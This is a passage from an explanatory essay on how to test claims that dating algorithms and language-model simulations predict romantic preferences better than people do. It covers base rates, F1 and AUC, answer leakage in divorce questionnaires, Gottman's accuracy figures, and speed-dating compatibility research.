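# Testing claims that algorithms predict human preferences better than people do

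## What a claim of better prediction says

Preference prediction means using data about people to estimate what they will like, choose or later be glad they chose. Streaming services use it to decide which films to show first, online shops to decide which products to suggest, and dating companies to decide who should meet whom. In an early example of computer dating, Jim Harvey and Phil Fialer used a questionnaire and an IBM 650 computer to pair 49 men with 49 women for a class project at Stanford in 1959. More recently, people have predicted preferences with language models, the systems behind chatbots, which can answer a survey question as a particular person might.

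Some people who build or sell such algorithms claim that the algorithms predict a person's preferences better than friends, partners or the person can. To test this, someone has to collect predictions from the algorithm and from the human, wait, and score both against what happened. Companies often word the claim too vaguely to test.

In 1966 a few Harvard graduates' company, Compatibility Research, charged students four dollars for a list of dates that a computer had picked. Its booklet, *Operation Match* (1966), promised that "you'll like your dates and they'll like you". Wes Myers, co-founder of the matchmaking company Keeper (2026), wrote of its AI system: "It does not guess who your ideal partner might be. It calculates." He titled a later passage "Why AI Beats a Human Matchmaker". In Axios' *AI wants to be your wingman* (2026), Celeste Amadon, who runs Known, an app whose AI interviews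 its users by voice, described the goal as an introduction from a friend who "understands you really, really well" but also knows everybody in the city.

### Four things the claims leave open

Nobody could check these statements as written, because each leaves open whose preference the algorithm predicts, which outcome counts, which human it beats, and by what measure.

The first question about a claim of better prediction is whose preference it concerns. Compatibility Research put thirty of its questions to each applicant twice, once about themselves and once about their ideal date, and told them that this "insures that you, not the computer, do the choosing". The computer looked up what applicants had written and did not predict what they wanted. Keeper's position is less clear. Myers writes that people have 33 preferences on average and can name about 10, and that someone who asks for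 ambition may really need stability. He also promises that Keeper will never override a client's stated criteria. If so, Keeper will never make the matches that could show whether it or the client was right.

The outcome can be just as vague. "Like" could mean an enjoyable evening or a marriage. eHarmony, the matching site that opened in 2000, defined it by comparison with other people. One of the company's researchers explained in the Association for Psychological Science's *For Modern-Day Cupids, Data Replaces Dating* that the site paired users only if their profiles resembled those of married couples in the top quarter for satisfaction. The outcome can also change while the reported figure stays the same. Keeper (2025) put the share of its first dates that result in marriage at 10%. Myers wrote the following year that 1 in 10 first dates led to "a long-term relationship".

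The human alternatives Compatibility Research had in mind were blind dates and college mixers, and it printed a customer's remark that the service was like having an Aunt Tillie with a girl for him to take out. Myers compares Keeper with professional matchmakers, who forget things, have biases and can handle perhaps 50 to 100 clients. Those are reasons to expect a machine to do better, but he describes no case in which Keeper and a matchmaker chose for the same people. Some claims don't compare an algorithm with people. In Founded's *How this Stanford student built a no swipe dating app*, the founder of the student service Date Drop claims that its matches become real dates at roughly ten times the rate of swipe apps.

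The last part of the claim is the measure. eHarmony used a count, 271 marriages a day, according to *eHarmony's algorithm of love* (Shambora, 2010). A count is evidence only if we know how many people used the site and how many of them would have married anyway. A rate depends on where the counting starts. Keeper's rate of 1 in 10 starts from first dates. Only 63% of its matches are mutually accepted and 37% of those reach a date, so the rate from the introduction onwards is about 1 in 43. Compatibility Research came closest to a usable measure in its application form, which asked students how successful they expected their dates to be. One of the answers, "as good as any blind date", gave a baseline for comparison.

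### Four kinds of preference

Suppose Ruth tells a dating site that she wants an ambitious partner, but swipes right on good-looking people. She goes on one date with someone ambitious and one with someone good-looking, and enjoys neither. Two years later she is happy with a man who is neither ambitious nor especially handsome.

Ruth's answer on the form is her stated preference, meaning what a person says they want, before or apart from choosing. Her swipes are a revealed preference, meaning what a person's choices or reactions show they want. Researchers often also count how much she likes someone on meeting them as a revealed preference, because it is a reaction, but I treat it separately because it may not match her swipe. The fourth measure is her later judgement, once she has lived with the choice. Four companies could each have an algorithm that perfectly predicts a different one of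 these, and each could claim, with some truth, to know what Ruth wants.

How far an algorithm can outperform Ruth also depends on the kind of preference. It can't do better than her on stated preference, because what she says is the outcome. She is less reliable at predicting how a particular evening will go, and less reliable still about her life in two years. Claims of superhuman insight make most sense for those later outcomes, which are also the slowest and most expensive to collect.

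What people say they prefer, whom they choose and whom they like on meeting can differ. Witmer, Rosenbusch and Meral (2025), in *The relative importance of looks, height, job, bio, intelligence, and homophily*, analysed 5,340 swiping decisions by 445 online daters to separate the weight of each attribute, which is a way to learn what people act on without asking them. Paul Eastwick, a psychologist at UC Davis, and his colleagues studied more than 6,000 people whom the matchmaking company Tawkify had set up on blind dates. Women generally say they prefer older partners, but on the dates both men and women were slightly more attracted to younger ones. The pattern appeared in romantic attraction, overall impression and willingness to go on a second date, and it held whether or not the partner was over the dater's stated maximum age (PsyPost, *Women also prefer younger romantic partners*). The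 Independent noted that the researchers did not look at whether attraction on a first date led to anything longer.

*Relational Consensus and Gendered Differentiation*, a study of the partner ideals of Chinese university students, suggests that some preferences are easier than others to put into words beforehand, which may be why people misdescribe their own tastes. Shared values and responsibility are familiar ways to describe a good partner. Physical attraction may depend more on a particular person's voice, manner and conversation, which people have not yet encountered when they fill in the form.

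One study can measure several kinds of preference in the same people. In *Promotion‐ or Prevention‐Focused Self‐Evaluation and the Preferential Pursuit*, 187 students completed an online questionnaire that included their relationship preferences. About 11 days later, they went on four-minute dates with 11 or 12 others, rated their liking after each date, and at the end said whom they would like to see again. The study therefore measured stated preference, liking on meeting and a choice, but not the judgement two years on.

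*AI Dating App* (Song, 2026) describes Erica Solberg, a 32-year-old in San Diego who said she might have swiped left on her first match from Known. When they met, they turned out to have a lot in common, but they went on only one date. Predicting whether she would swipe right, whether they would have much in common and whether they would go on a second date would have required three separate answers about the same man.

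### Predicting, recommending and causing

An algorithm predicts when it gives a number or a yes-or-no answer for an outcome that hasn't happened yet. It recommends when it picks which options a person sees. It causes a better outcome if the person ends up better off than they would have been without it. Companies tend to treat these as the same thing in their slogans, but an algorithm can do any one without the others.

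A program can predict without recommending anyone. For example, one that forecasts break-ups from a couple's own account of their quarrels might be very accurate. Recommending without much prediction is also common. Researchers at Imperial College London who reworked a dating site's algorithm say the site had filtered profiles partly on a broad assumption that graduates want partners with a similar education. That rule affects whom people see without predicting how one particular person will feel about another. According to South China Morning Post's *No more swiping* (2026), Marie Lansley, a Known user in San Francisco, received a match with a written summary of why the two could be compatible. He was not her type, and she was not keen to pay the $15 to meet him.

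People overlook that a matching service can cause dates without predicting who will like whom. Known's app sets the time of the date, books the restaurant and opens messaging between the pair only on the morning they meet. The fee discourages no-shows. If the company kept all of this but paired people at random, it would quite possibly still produce more dates per match than an app on which two people trade messages until one stops replying. Date Drop's tenfold figure might be due to compatibility or logistics, and we can't tell which from the number.

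Accurate prediction can make things worse once a company acts on it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models media platforms that infer what users want from what they do, although users sometimes choose in the moment against what they actually want. The platform shifts its content in whatever direction raises engagement, meaning time and activity on the site. More engagement makes users happier in some directions, but in others it makes them less happy until they abruptly quit. This can happen even if the platform forecasts their behaviour correctly throughout. The result comes from a mathematical model, not a measurement of any real platform, but it shows that a platform can predict the preferences people reveal through their behaviour without serving them well. Asking people what they want is one possible remedy. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed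 Preferences in News Curation* (2026), which used surveys and feed-building tasks with young American adults, concluded that ranking news by stated preferences could usefully complement ranking by engagement.

A causal claim needs a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Britain's Advertising Standards Authority held that consumers would take eHarmony's phrase "scientifically proven matching system" to mean that the service gave them a significantly greater chance of finding lasting love than they would have without it. Showing that couples who score high on a compatibility test have happy marriages would not be enough to prove this, because they might have found each other, or someone equally good, without the service.

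### Measures of a good prediction

Correlation is the usual measure of how closely predictions track outcomes. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. If an algorithm scores five of Ruth's dates 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and she rates them 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5, the correlation is 0.8.

Variance explained is the share of the differences in an outcome that a prediction accounts for. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the predictions' total squared error to the total squared error from guessing the average every time. If Ruth rates three dates 4, 6 and 8, guessing 6 each time gives squared errors of 4, 0 and 4, which sum to 8. Predictions of 5, 6 and 7 give a sum of 2, so they explain 1 − 2/8, or 75%. Predictions of 8, 6 and 4 give a sum of 32 and explain −300%, which means they are less accurate than guessing the average. Predictions of 5, 6 and 7 correlate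 perfectly with Ruth's ratings but still miss a quarter of the variance, because correlation ignores whether predictions are on the right scale. When they are, variance explained is the correlation squared.

A baseline is the simpler alternative that a prediction must beat. If an algorithm picks the better of two dates for Ruth 60 times in 100, it beats a coin flip by 10, but if her sister picks the better one 58 times, it beats her by only 2. Most disputes over claims of better prediction are about which baseline is fair.

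Held-out data are cases that a model's makers set aside while building it and use only to test it. A model built on 800 dates might reach a correlation of 0.5 on those dates but only 0.1 on 200 held-out dates. The 0.1 is the better estimate of how well it predicts new dates, because the model had partly fitted quirks of the original 800.

Incremental validity is what a prediction adds to the other available predictions. If Ruth's own forecasts explain 10% of the variance in her ratings, the algorithm's explain 11%, and the two together explain 12%, then the algorithm predicts better than Ruth but adds only 2 percentage points to what her forecasts explain. Conversely, an algorithm that uses information Ruth lacks may predict less accurately than she does and still be useful.

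Correlations are easier to interpret when converted into choices. If predictions and outcomes both follow a bell curve with a correlation of $r$, the chance that the option with the higher prediction is the better of two is $1/2 + \arcsin(r)/\pi$. The last column below gives the average gain over a random pick on a ten-point rating, assuming ratings have a standard deviation (their typical distance from the average) of 2 points.

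| Correlation | Variance explained | Better of two picked | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 53 times in 100 | 0.11 points |
| 0.3 | 9% | 60 times in 100 | 0.34 points |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67 times in 100 | 0.56 points |
| 1 | 100% | 100 times in 100 | 1.13 points |

So a correlation of 0.1 predicts any single choice barely better than a coin flip, and even a correlation of 0.5 gets one choice in three wrong. The preference for youth in the blind-date study is near the bottom of this range. tutor2u reports that participants preferred the younger of two partners about 55% of the time, which is a correlation of roughly 0.16 by the same formula.

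A small correlation can still be useful, because an algorithm usually chooses from many people, not just two. Suppose a friend's judgement correlates 0.3 with how much Ruth will like someone, and the friend picks the best of 200 acquaintances. An algorithm that picks from 10,000 people does equally well on average with a correlation of only 0.21, provided the larger pool is as good on average and everyone in it is free to meet her. Amadon's friend who knows the whole city could therefore make better introductions while understanding Ruth less well. Those better matches would benefit her, but they would not show that the algorithm predicts her preferences better than her friend does.

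### Questions for a claim

Once a claim specifies the preference, the outcome, the rival and the measure, these questions remain:

1. Does the algorithm beat a guess based on what usually happens, on held-out data, using only information that exists when someone needs the prediction?
2. Does it predict whom this person in particular will like, or only who is popular with everyone?
3. Does it beat the person's own answers, or add anything to them?
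4. Does it beat other people who might do the predicting, such as strangers, friends, partners, or the surrogates who make medical choices for patients who can't?
5. Is it accurate about individuals, or only about the average of a crowd?
6. Who got into the data, and would the result hold for those who didn't?
7. Does the prediction change what it predicts, for instance because two people who hear that they are compatible try harder?
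8. What evidence has the company published, and can outsiders check it if the algorithm is secret?
9. What test could decide the claim, and what result would make the company withdraw it?

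## Better than chance: base rates, leaked answers and fresh data

Of the speed dates that researchers gave the language model GPT-4 to judge, 23% ended in a match. Predicting "no match" for every date would be right 77% of the time, without knowing anything about the people involved. So an algorithm that is 80% accurate on those dates is 3 points better than that prediction, and one that is 75% accurate is worse.

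The 23% is the base rate, meaning how often the outcome happens in the group that the predictions are about. If it happens in a share $b$ of cases, always guessing the more common result is right in a share $b$ or $1-b$ of them, whichever is larger. Accuracy is therefore least informative when the outcome is rare, and the outcomes that people care about most tend to be rare. If one first date in ten leads to marriage, as Keeper reported for the dates it arranged, then predicting that none will is 90% accurate.

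### A hundred dates

Suppose an algorithm predicts the results of 100 speed dates, of which 23 are matches.

| | Match | No match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm predicts a match | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Algorithm predicts no match | 11 | 65 | 76 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

It is right 12 + 65 = 77 times, as often as the constant guess. But it finds about half of the matches while the constant guess finds none, so we need measures that distinguish the two.

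Precision is the share of predicted matches that turn out to be matches, here 12 of 24, or 50%. Recall is the share of actual matches that the algorithm predicted, here 12 of 23, or 52%. Predicting more matches usually raises recall but lowers precision. F1 combines the two as twice their product divided by their sum, which here is 0.51. It is 1 if the algorithm finds every match with no false alarms, and close to 0 if either precision or recall is close to 0.

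F1 also depends on the base rate. An algorithm that predicts a match every time has a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the base rate. On the dates in the table, its F1 would be 0.37. If a researcher throws out enough non-matches that half of the remaining dates are matches, the same rule gets 0.67. Researchers often balance data this way because a model that sees few matches in training may end up predicting none, but an F1 from a balanced set doesn't measure how well the algorithm would do at a real event.

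AUC ("area under the curve") avoids the problem. It is the chance that the algorithm scores a randomly chosen match higher than a randomly chosen non-match. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table contains 23 × 77 = 1,771 pairs of one match and one non-match, and an algorithm with an AUC of 0.60 would put about 1,063 of them in the right order. Adding or removing non-matches at random leaves AUC about the same.

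Accuracy can also miss real predictive ability. A reader of the blog post *Using machine learning to predict romantic compatibility* gave the example of an outcome with a base rate of 60%, where the best possible predictions for individual cases range only from 55% to 65%. Even a forecaster who knew these probabilities would predict "yes" every time, because they are all above 50%, and so would be no more accurate than a constant guess. AUC would still show that the forecaster ranked the cases better than chance.

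### Simulated dates

Much of the work on algorithmic matchmaking uses one dataset, from speed dates that researchers ran for Columbia University students between 2002 and 2004. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), students first filled in a survey about their preferences and expectations. They then met each partner for four minutes, rated the partner on six attributes, and marked whether they wanted to meet again. A match means that both students wanted to meet again.

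The post on romantic compatibility gives base rates for the larger events, which held about 2,500 dates. Men said yes to 48% of their partners and women to 33%, and 15.5% of the dates were matches. Always predicting "no match" would therefore be 84.5% accurate. The post's model, based on how each person had fared on other dates, was 85.7% accurate. It found only 17% of the matches, and 37% of the matches it predicted were wrong, so its F1 score was about 0.27.

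In *Love First, Know Later*, Shang, Yan and Liu (2025) used language models to simulate dates. One model turned each student's survey answers into a character sketch of 300 to 500 words, a second played out a conversation between two of these characters, and a third, the observer, read the conversation and rated the pair. The observer's ratings used only information from before the real date and reached an AUC of 0.60. Logistic regression, a standard method that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, reached 0.61, and a simple measure of similarity between the two profiles reached 0.54.

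Shang and colleagues conclude that the language models beat the baselines, and the observer's F1 is slightly higher than the regression's, at 0.67 against 0.66. But always predicting a match also scores 0.67 when half the dates are matches. Their test set was probably close to that balance, because a ranking with an AUC of 0.60 would normally get an F1 of about 0.3 at best at a match rate of 15.5%. When they added signals from the date itself, the observer's F1 stayed at 0.67 and the regression's fell to 0.61.

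An AUC of 0.60, like a small correlation, can still help a company that chooses from many people. If the scores follow bell curves and 15.5% of all possible pairs would match, about 25% of the pairs in the top-scoring tenth would match. The company could get the same result from the regression, without simulating conversations.

Simulation may improve. Shang and colleagues prove that their matches approach the best possible ones as the simulated people behave more like the real ones, provided that a few critical moments decide a relationship and that people behave consistently in them. They ran the conversations on Mistral-Nemo, a small model, and today's models are far stronger. I expect a stronger model to write a more convincing date, but I am less sure it would predict the real one better, because it would still know only what the student had put in the survey.

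In *CogniPair*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a larger model, GPT-4o, and a more elaborate design. They built a "digital twin" for each of the 551 Columbia participants, an agent with separate modules for emotion, memory, planning, social norms and goals, and simulated dates of eight conversation turns between the twins. They report that the twins predicted match decisions with 77.8% accuracy, compared with 69.1% for a rival design in which several agents debate.

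Whether that is good depends on what the twins were predicting. If it was mutual matches, which occurred 15.5% of the time, always guessing "no match" would beat them by almost 7 points. But Ye and colleagues also use "match decisions" to mean one person's yes or no about seeing a partner again. Students said yes about 41% of the time, so always guessing "no" would be 59% accurate, about 19 points worse than the twins. The results table gives accuracy and a correlation with human match patterns for each version of the system, but neither figure shows which outcome the twins were predicting.

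A later paper by largely the same team offers a clue. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognibit*, scored several simpler methods on the Columbia data and listed them beside CogniPair's 77.8%, with an F1 for each of the simpler methods. From an accuracy and an F1 one can work out a minimum for the share of positive cases in a test set. If $e$ is the error rate and $t$ is the share of all cases that a method correctly predicted as positive, then

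$$F_1 = \frac{2t}{2t + e}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \frac{F_1 \, e}{2(1 - F_1)}.$$

The cosine similarity method, which compares two profiles, has an accuracy of 42.0% and an F1 of 0.589. Together these imply that true positives made up 42% of the test cases ($t = 0.42$), so at least 42% of the cases were positive. That is nearly three times the match rate and about the rate at which individual students said yes. The table's title calls the task match prediction, but the numbers fit one person's decision much better. If CogniPair's figure also refers to one person's decision, it beats a constant guess by a large margin.

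In the twins' other test, twenty people watched recordings of their own twins on simulated dates and agreed with the twins' choices 74% of the time. If the people and their twins had each said yes to a random 80% of the dates, they would have agreed 68% of the time, so the 74% means little until we know how often each said yes.

### Leaked answers

The best of the simpler methods in the Cognibit paper, a logistic regression, had an accuracy of 75.3% and an AUC of 0.84. Its inputs included the ratings that students gave their partners after the date. Someone who has just given a partner 9 for attractiveness and 8 for fun has more or less told you whether they want to meet again. This is leakage, meaning the inputs contain information that would not exist when anyone needs the prediction. A matchmaker has to choose the pair before they meet, when there are no ratings. With only the information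 from before the date, the Cognibit scorer's accuracy was 65.7%.

Ye and colleagues point out the problem with the regression themselves. They argue that CogniPair had a harder task because it used profiles made before the date. That may be true, but CogniPair's accuracy rose with the number of "time points" in its model of what each person wanted. It was 58.9% with preferences from before the event, 69.4% with the next set added and 77.8% with all of them. If the twins formed the later preferences on their simulated dates, no answers leaked, but if the students gave them after their real dates, the true forecast is 58.9%, and always predicting "no" does as well.

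Testing on held-out data does not catch leakage, because the held-out cases contain the leaked answers too. A clear example is a questionnaire about divorce. Mustafa Kemal Yöntem and colleagues, who published the data in 2019, collected 170 sets of responses in Turkey to 54 statements about trust, shared values and how the couple handled quarrels. Shang and colleagues used the responses as a second test of their method, to see whether it could predict how a marriage would turn out. Logistic regression reached an AUC of 1.00, meaning it ranked every divorced case above every married one.

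The regression did not foresee divorce, which no one can do that accurately. About half of the respondents had already divorced, and they answered by looking back on the marriage that had ended. The researchers included married people only if they were happy and had no thought of divorce. So the regression only had to distinguish people describing a failed marriage from people describing a happy one. The data included no married couples who might or might not separate within five years, the cases a counsellor would want help with.

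The simulation predicted divorce less well than the regression on the same questionnaire answers. Shang and colleagues had a language model create a husband and a wife from each set of answers and simulated the couple facing crises such as a job offer 2,000 miles away. An observer model then estimated how likely they were to divorce, with an AUC of 0.92. The observer was also given the questionnaire answers, so this score is not evidence that the simulated scenes helped.

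Other researchers have treated scores like these as evidence that a model can predict the future. *Predicting Divorce Prospect Using Ensemble Learning* reports 100% accuracy on a divorce questionnaire and presents the answers as information about whether a marriage is likely to end. It used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the other four. This checks whether the model works on people it wasn't trained on, but it doesn't address when people answered the questionnaire. *Divorce prediction using machine learning algorithms in Ha’il region, KSA* tried the scale on new respondents in Saudi Arabia and got accuracies from 80% to 92%. It recommends the scale to ministries for early detection. But separating troubled marriages from happy ones, even in many countries, doesn't show whether the scale can identify the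 happy marriages that will fail.

To find that out, someone has to question or observe couples while they are married, and then wait.

### John Gottman's divorce predictions

John Gottman, a psychologist at the University of Washington, published a study with Kim Buehlman and Lynn Katz in 1992 in which married couples answered open-ended questions about the history of their relationship and then spent 15 minutes in a laboratory discussing two problem areas, according to Rowcliffe's *151 Marital Predictions*. Three years later the researchers asked whether the couples were still married. For a 1998 article, Gottman's team videotaped newlyweds discussing a contentious topic for 15 minutes and coded the tapes for signs such as criticism, defensiveness and a lip curled in contempt. They checked on the couples three to six years later, according to *Can Dr. John Gottman Really Predict the Success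 of a Marriage* (2016), a repost of a Slate article.

Gottman's accuracy figures for predicting divorce made him famous. The 1992 study reported 93.6%. In 2000 the University of Washington announced that a tool studied by a team led by Sybil Carrère had predicted with 87% accuracy which newlyweds would divorce within four to six years, and with 81% accuracy which marriages would survive after seven to nine. A Slate Star Codex review of one of Gottman's books quotes his claim that he needs as little as five minutes with a couple and averages 91% over three studies. Mikhail's *Researchers who have studied over 40,000 couples can predict divorce* gave the figure as 94% in a Fortune headline.

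These studies don't have the questionnaire's flaw. The tapes were recorded years before the divorces, so the outcome could not have leaked into them. The problems are the base rate and when the researchers wrote the formula that turned a tape into a prediction.

The Gottman Institute's *Research FAQ* defends the newlywed figures by comparing the couples to an urn with 130 white balls for the marriages that lasted and 17 red ones for the divorces. It argues that someone picking blindly would have next to no chance of sorting them with 90% accuracy. That is true, but calling every ball white would be right 88% of the time. Accuracy of 90% on those 147 couples could mean finding ten of the 17 divorces and wrongly flagging eight lasting marriages, which would be impressive, or finding only two divorces and flagging no one else.

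The institute's best evidence is another study, in which Gottman picked out all seven couples who divorced among 56. Guessing that every couple would stay together would have been right for 49 of the 56 but found none of the seven. The chance of naming exactly those seven at random is about 1 in 232 million. If he wrote the names down in advance, base rates cannot explain the result.

Critics dispute whether Gottman did anything equivalent. Good Authority, a blog by political scientists, quotes the journalist Laurie Abraham, who wrote that each of his papers rests on "a new equation created after the fact by a computer model" and that he never tried an old equation on new couples. The Gottman Institute replies that only his first study, in 1980, searched the data for patterns, and that each of the six that followed began with a hypothesis about which factors lead to divorce. Both accounts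 could be accurate, because a researcher can decide in advance that contempt matters and still let a computer choose its weight relative to a dozen other measurements once the divorces are known.

That freedom is enough to cause overfitting, in which a formula fits accidents of the cases used to build it along with any general pattern. Suppose a laboratory studying the 56 couples with seven divorces also records 50 traits that have nothing to do with divorce, each found in half of all couples. Each trait has an 8 in 128 chance, or about 6%, of appearing in at least six of the seven divorced couples, so about three of the 50 will. A rule that flags couples with all three traits will flag at least four of the seven divorced couples, because each trait is missing from at most one, but only about six of the 49 lasting marriages. The rule seems to predict divorce, but among new couples it would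 flag one in eight of those who later divorce and one in eight of those who don't.

Gottman's measurements were surely better than these worthless traits. Testing his formula on couples not used to fit it would show how much better. Richard Heyman and Amy Smith Slep ran this test on a divorce formula of their own in *The Hazards of Predicting Divorce Without Crossvalidation* (2001). Their formula was noticeably less accurate on the held-out couples than on those used to fit it, especially at identifying couples who had divorced. Because they tested the general method rather than Gottman's own formulas, their result doesn't show how much accuracy his would have lost. The marriage researcher who writes the blog Sliding vs Deciding says that researchers across the field who report over 90% accuracy have classified couples after the fact, and that the same models will do less well on new data.

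Heyman and Slep also warned about the base rate. Abraham illustrated the problem by assuming that Gottman's equation wrongly flags 20% of lasting marriages and misses 20% of divorces. Among 1,000 newlywed couples who divorce at the same rate as those in the urn, about 116 would divorce, and the equation would flag 93 of them. It would also flag 177 of the 884 couples who stay together. Only 34% of the 270 flagged couples would divorce, even though the equation classifies 80% of all couples correctly.

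A rate of 34% against a base rate of 12% is useful to a therapist deciding whom to invite to a free course, but it is a poor reason for a couple to give up.

Some of Gottman's findings have held up better than his accuracy percentages. The Gottman Institute says that Rand Conger's group at Iowa State University replicated some of the divorce studies, and that Gottman tested rival theories against his own and published the results. If contempt and withdrawal are also associated with later divorce in other laboratories' studies, that is a real discovery about marriage, even if the 94% accuracy doesn't hold up. But replicating that pattern wouldn't confirm the 94%, which is specific to one formula and one group of couples.

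The institute concedes something close to this, calling the 94% figure a source of confusion. It explains that Gottman can say only that a couple behaves like the couples who divorced in the 1992 study. To test whether this resemblance predicts divorce, someone would have to apply the 1992 formula, unchanged, to couples who are married now and count how many of those it flagged later divorced.

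## Compatibility, as distinct from general appeal

In 1966 the psychologist Elaine Walster and her colleagues advertised a "Computer Match Dance" to students. The 752 students who took part filled in a questionnaire, believing a computer would use it to find them a similar partner. The researchers actually paired them at random, except that they never paired a man with a taller woman. Four judges had rated each student's looks after seeing them only briefly, and during an intermission the researchers asked the students how they liked their dates.

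Men and women both liked good-looking dates more, and looks mattered more than intelligence or personality. Good-looking students were also harder to please. An algorithm that had only the judges' ratings of looks could therefore have predicted the students' opinions of their dates better than chance, without any information about whether two particular students suited each other. It would have predicted a high score for an attractive date, and a slightly lower one if the student giving the score was also attractive.

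The dance can't show whether some pairs suited each other, because each student rated only one date. If a woman liked her partner a lot, he may have been a man everybody likes, she may have been easy to please, or they may have got on unusually well. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need several people to meet the same set of dates.

### Three parts of a rating

Suppose Ruth, Nina and Olga each go on a date with Adam, Ben and Carl, and rate them out of ten.

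| | Adam | Ben | Carl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 8 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Nina | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Olga | 7 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The actor effect is how much a person tends to like everyone they meet. Ruth's ratings average 6 and the overall average is 5, so her actor effect is 1. Nina's is 0 and Olga's is −1. The partner effect is how much a person tends to be liked by everyone they meet, which is 2 for Adam, 0 for Ben and −2 for Carl. The relationship effect is how much one person likes another beyond those two effects, and it is what "compatibility" means here. If $y_{ij}$ is the rating that person $i$ gives date $j$, then

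$$y_{ij} = m + a_i + p_j + c_{ij},$$

where $m$ is the overall average, $a_i$ the actor effect, $p_j$ the partner effect and $c_{ij}$ the relationship effect. Ruth's 7 for Ben is 5 + 1 + 0 + 1, so their relationship effect is 1. The same subtraction gives the other eight:

| Relationship effect | Adam | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Nina | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Olga | 1 | −1 | 0 |

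Nina's effect with Carl is positive because she likes him more than we would expect from how she rates other people and how other people rate him. He is still her least favourite of the three, and she would rather see Adam.

An algorithm that recommends Adam to everyone correctly identifies each woman's favourite using only his popularity. If it also predicts that every woman will rate Adam 7, Ben 5 and Carl 3, its predictions correlate 0.82 with the actual ratings and explain 67% of the variance. Accounting for how generously each woman rates would raise that to 83%. The remaining 17% is compatibility, which the algorithm has not predicted at all.

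A company could therefore report impressive accuracy without being able to tell who is compatible with whom. The same doubt applies to the language models that simulated speed dates and predicted which ones became matches with an AUC of 0.60, because popular people match more often whoever they meet.

Popularity is of less use to a matchmaker who has to find someone for everybody. If each woman gets one man, every actor effect and every partner effect appears once in the total, and each set sums to zero. The three ratings then add up to 15 plus the relationship effects of the pairs. Pairing Ruth with Ben, Nina with Carl and Olga with Adam gives the best total, 18, and the worst arrangement gives 12. So only compatibility can improve the average, although Nina might not thank the matchmaker for Carl. (The men's ratings of the women would need a grid of their own.)

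Real ratings also contain noise. If Ruth gave Ben a 7 because she had just received good news, the subtraction would count her mood as compatibility. Researchers reduce this problem by asking several questions about the same date and checking whether the answers agree.

### What questionnaires predicted at Northwestern

Speed dating produces a grid like Ruth's in one evening. Joel, Eastwick and Finkel, in *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (2017), used two sets of speed-dating events for Northwestern University students, one in 2005 with 163 students and one in 2007 with 187. A week or two before the event, the students completed a half-hour online questionnaire about their personality, attachment style (how secure people feel in close relationships), values, wellbeing, interest in casual sex, view of their own attractiveness, and preferences in a partner. The researchers used 182 measures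 from the 2005 questionnaire and 112 from the 2007 one.

Each student then had about 12 four-minute dates with students of the opposite sex. After each date, they rated three statements from 1 to 9: that they really liked the person, were sexually attracted to them, and were likely to say yes to them. The outcome, which the researchers called romantic desire, was the average of the three ratings.

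They first checked that there was some compatibility to predict. Relationship effects accounted for 31% to 36% of the differences in desire, more than partner effects (23% to 26%) or actor effects (12% to 14%). The rest was measurement error. The relationship effects were also fairly consistent across the three statements, with a reliability above 0.8 on a scale where 1 means no noise. This shows that students were not answering at random, but they might have answered differently a week later.

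Joel and colleagues used random forests to predict the three effects. This machine learning method averages many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of splits. A tree might first separate dates with outgoing men from the rest, then split only the first group by whether the woman had low self-esteem. Because the later split depends on the earlier one, a tree can pick up a combination of traits that no researcher thought to look for. Each model had 5,000 trees. The software built each tree from a random part of the data and scored it on the rest. The compatibility models used both people's answers, so the 2005 models had 362 inputs for 958 dates.

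The table gives the range of results across three ways of choosing which measures to keep. The last column is for a separate set of models that used impressions students recorded just after each date.

| | Variance explained by questionnaires | Correlation when a 2005 model predicted 2007 | Variance explained by impressions after the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor effects | 5% to 18% | 0.19 | 72% to 83% |
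| Partner effects | 18% to 27% | 0.26 | 92% to 94% |
| Relationship effects, men's desire | −5% to 0% | −0.06 | 20% to 29% |
| Relationship effects, women's desire | −3% to 1% | 0.02 | 17% to 27% |

The questionnaires predicted, with modest accuracy, who would be popular and who would be easy to please. People who rated themselves attractive were more desired, and people who expected to be choosy did turn out to be choosy. But the models could not predict whom a student would especially like. Most did slightly worse than guessing that every pair was equally compatible. For women's desire in the 2007 sample, the strictest selection procedure kept none of the measures.

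The middle column is the study's best evidence because it shows how the models did on new people, the test Gottman's critics wanted for his divorce formulas. The researchers built models on the 2005 students, using the 87 measures included in both questionnaires, and applied them to the 2007 students. Converted to choices, a correlation of 0.26 means that the model would identify the more popular of two students about 58 times in 100. For compatibility, it would do no better than chance.

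Joel and colleagues tested in two ways whether the method was at fault. One test, shown in the last column of the table, used the same method with 18 to 20 impressions from just after each date, such as how intelligent the other person seemed. These impressions explained a fair share of the relationship effects, and the most useful one was how much chemistry the student had felt. Random forests can therefore find compatibility in data of this size. The result isn't a forecast, though, because a student who reports chemistry with someone has nearly answered the question about desire.

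In the second check they simulated speed daters and computed how much each desired the others from made-up preferences and traits. Desire depended on the combination of one person's preferences with the other's traits in some versions but not in others. The random forests detected the combinations when they existed, even when the data also included irrelevant random variables. They were about as accurate as a regression in which the researchers had specified the combinations in advance.

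### Can anyone predict compatibility before two people meet?

Joel and colleagues suspect that romantic desire is hard to predict, more like an earthquake than a chemical reaction. They reason that students especially liked some of their dates, that the questionnaires covered the traits psychologists consider important, and that the method could have found a pattern among those traits. It found none in either sample, so compatibility may come from what happens between two people once they start talking.

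This would be bad news for companies that sell personal matches based on a questionnaire. But they could question each step, and some of their objections would be good.

The two samples were small for machine learning, with 350 students and 2,050 dates between them, but large enough to reveal a strong, simple rule. In a sample of 958 dates, chance typically moves a correlation by about 0.03, so a rule such as "outgoing people like outgoing people" would be easy to see if it correlated 0.2 with compatibility. Joel and colleagues point out that earlier studies had tested rules of this kind, and that sharing interests had hardly any effect on attraction when people met.

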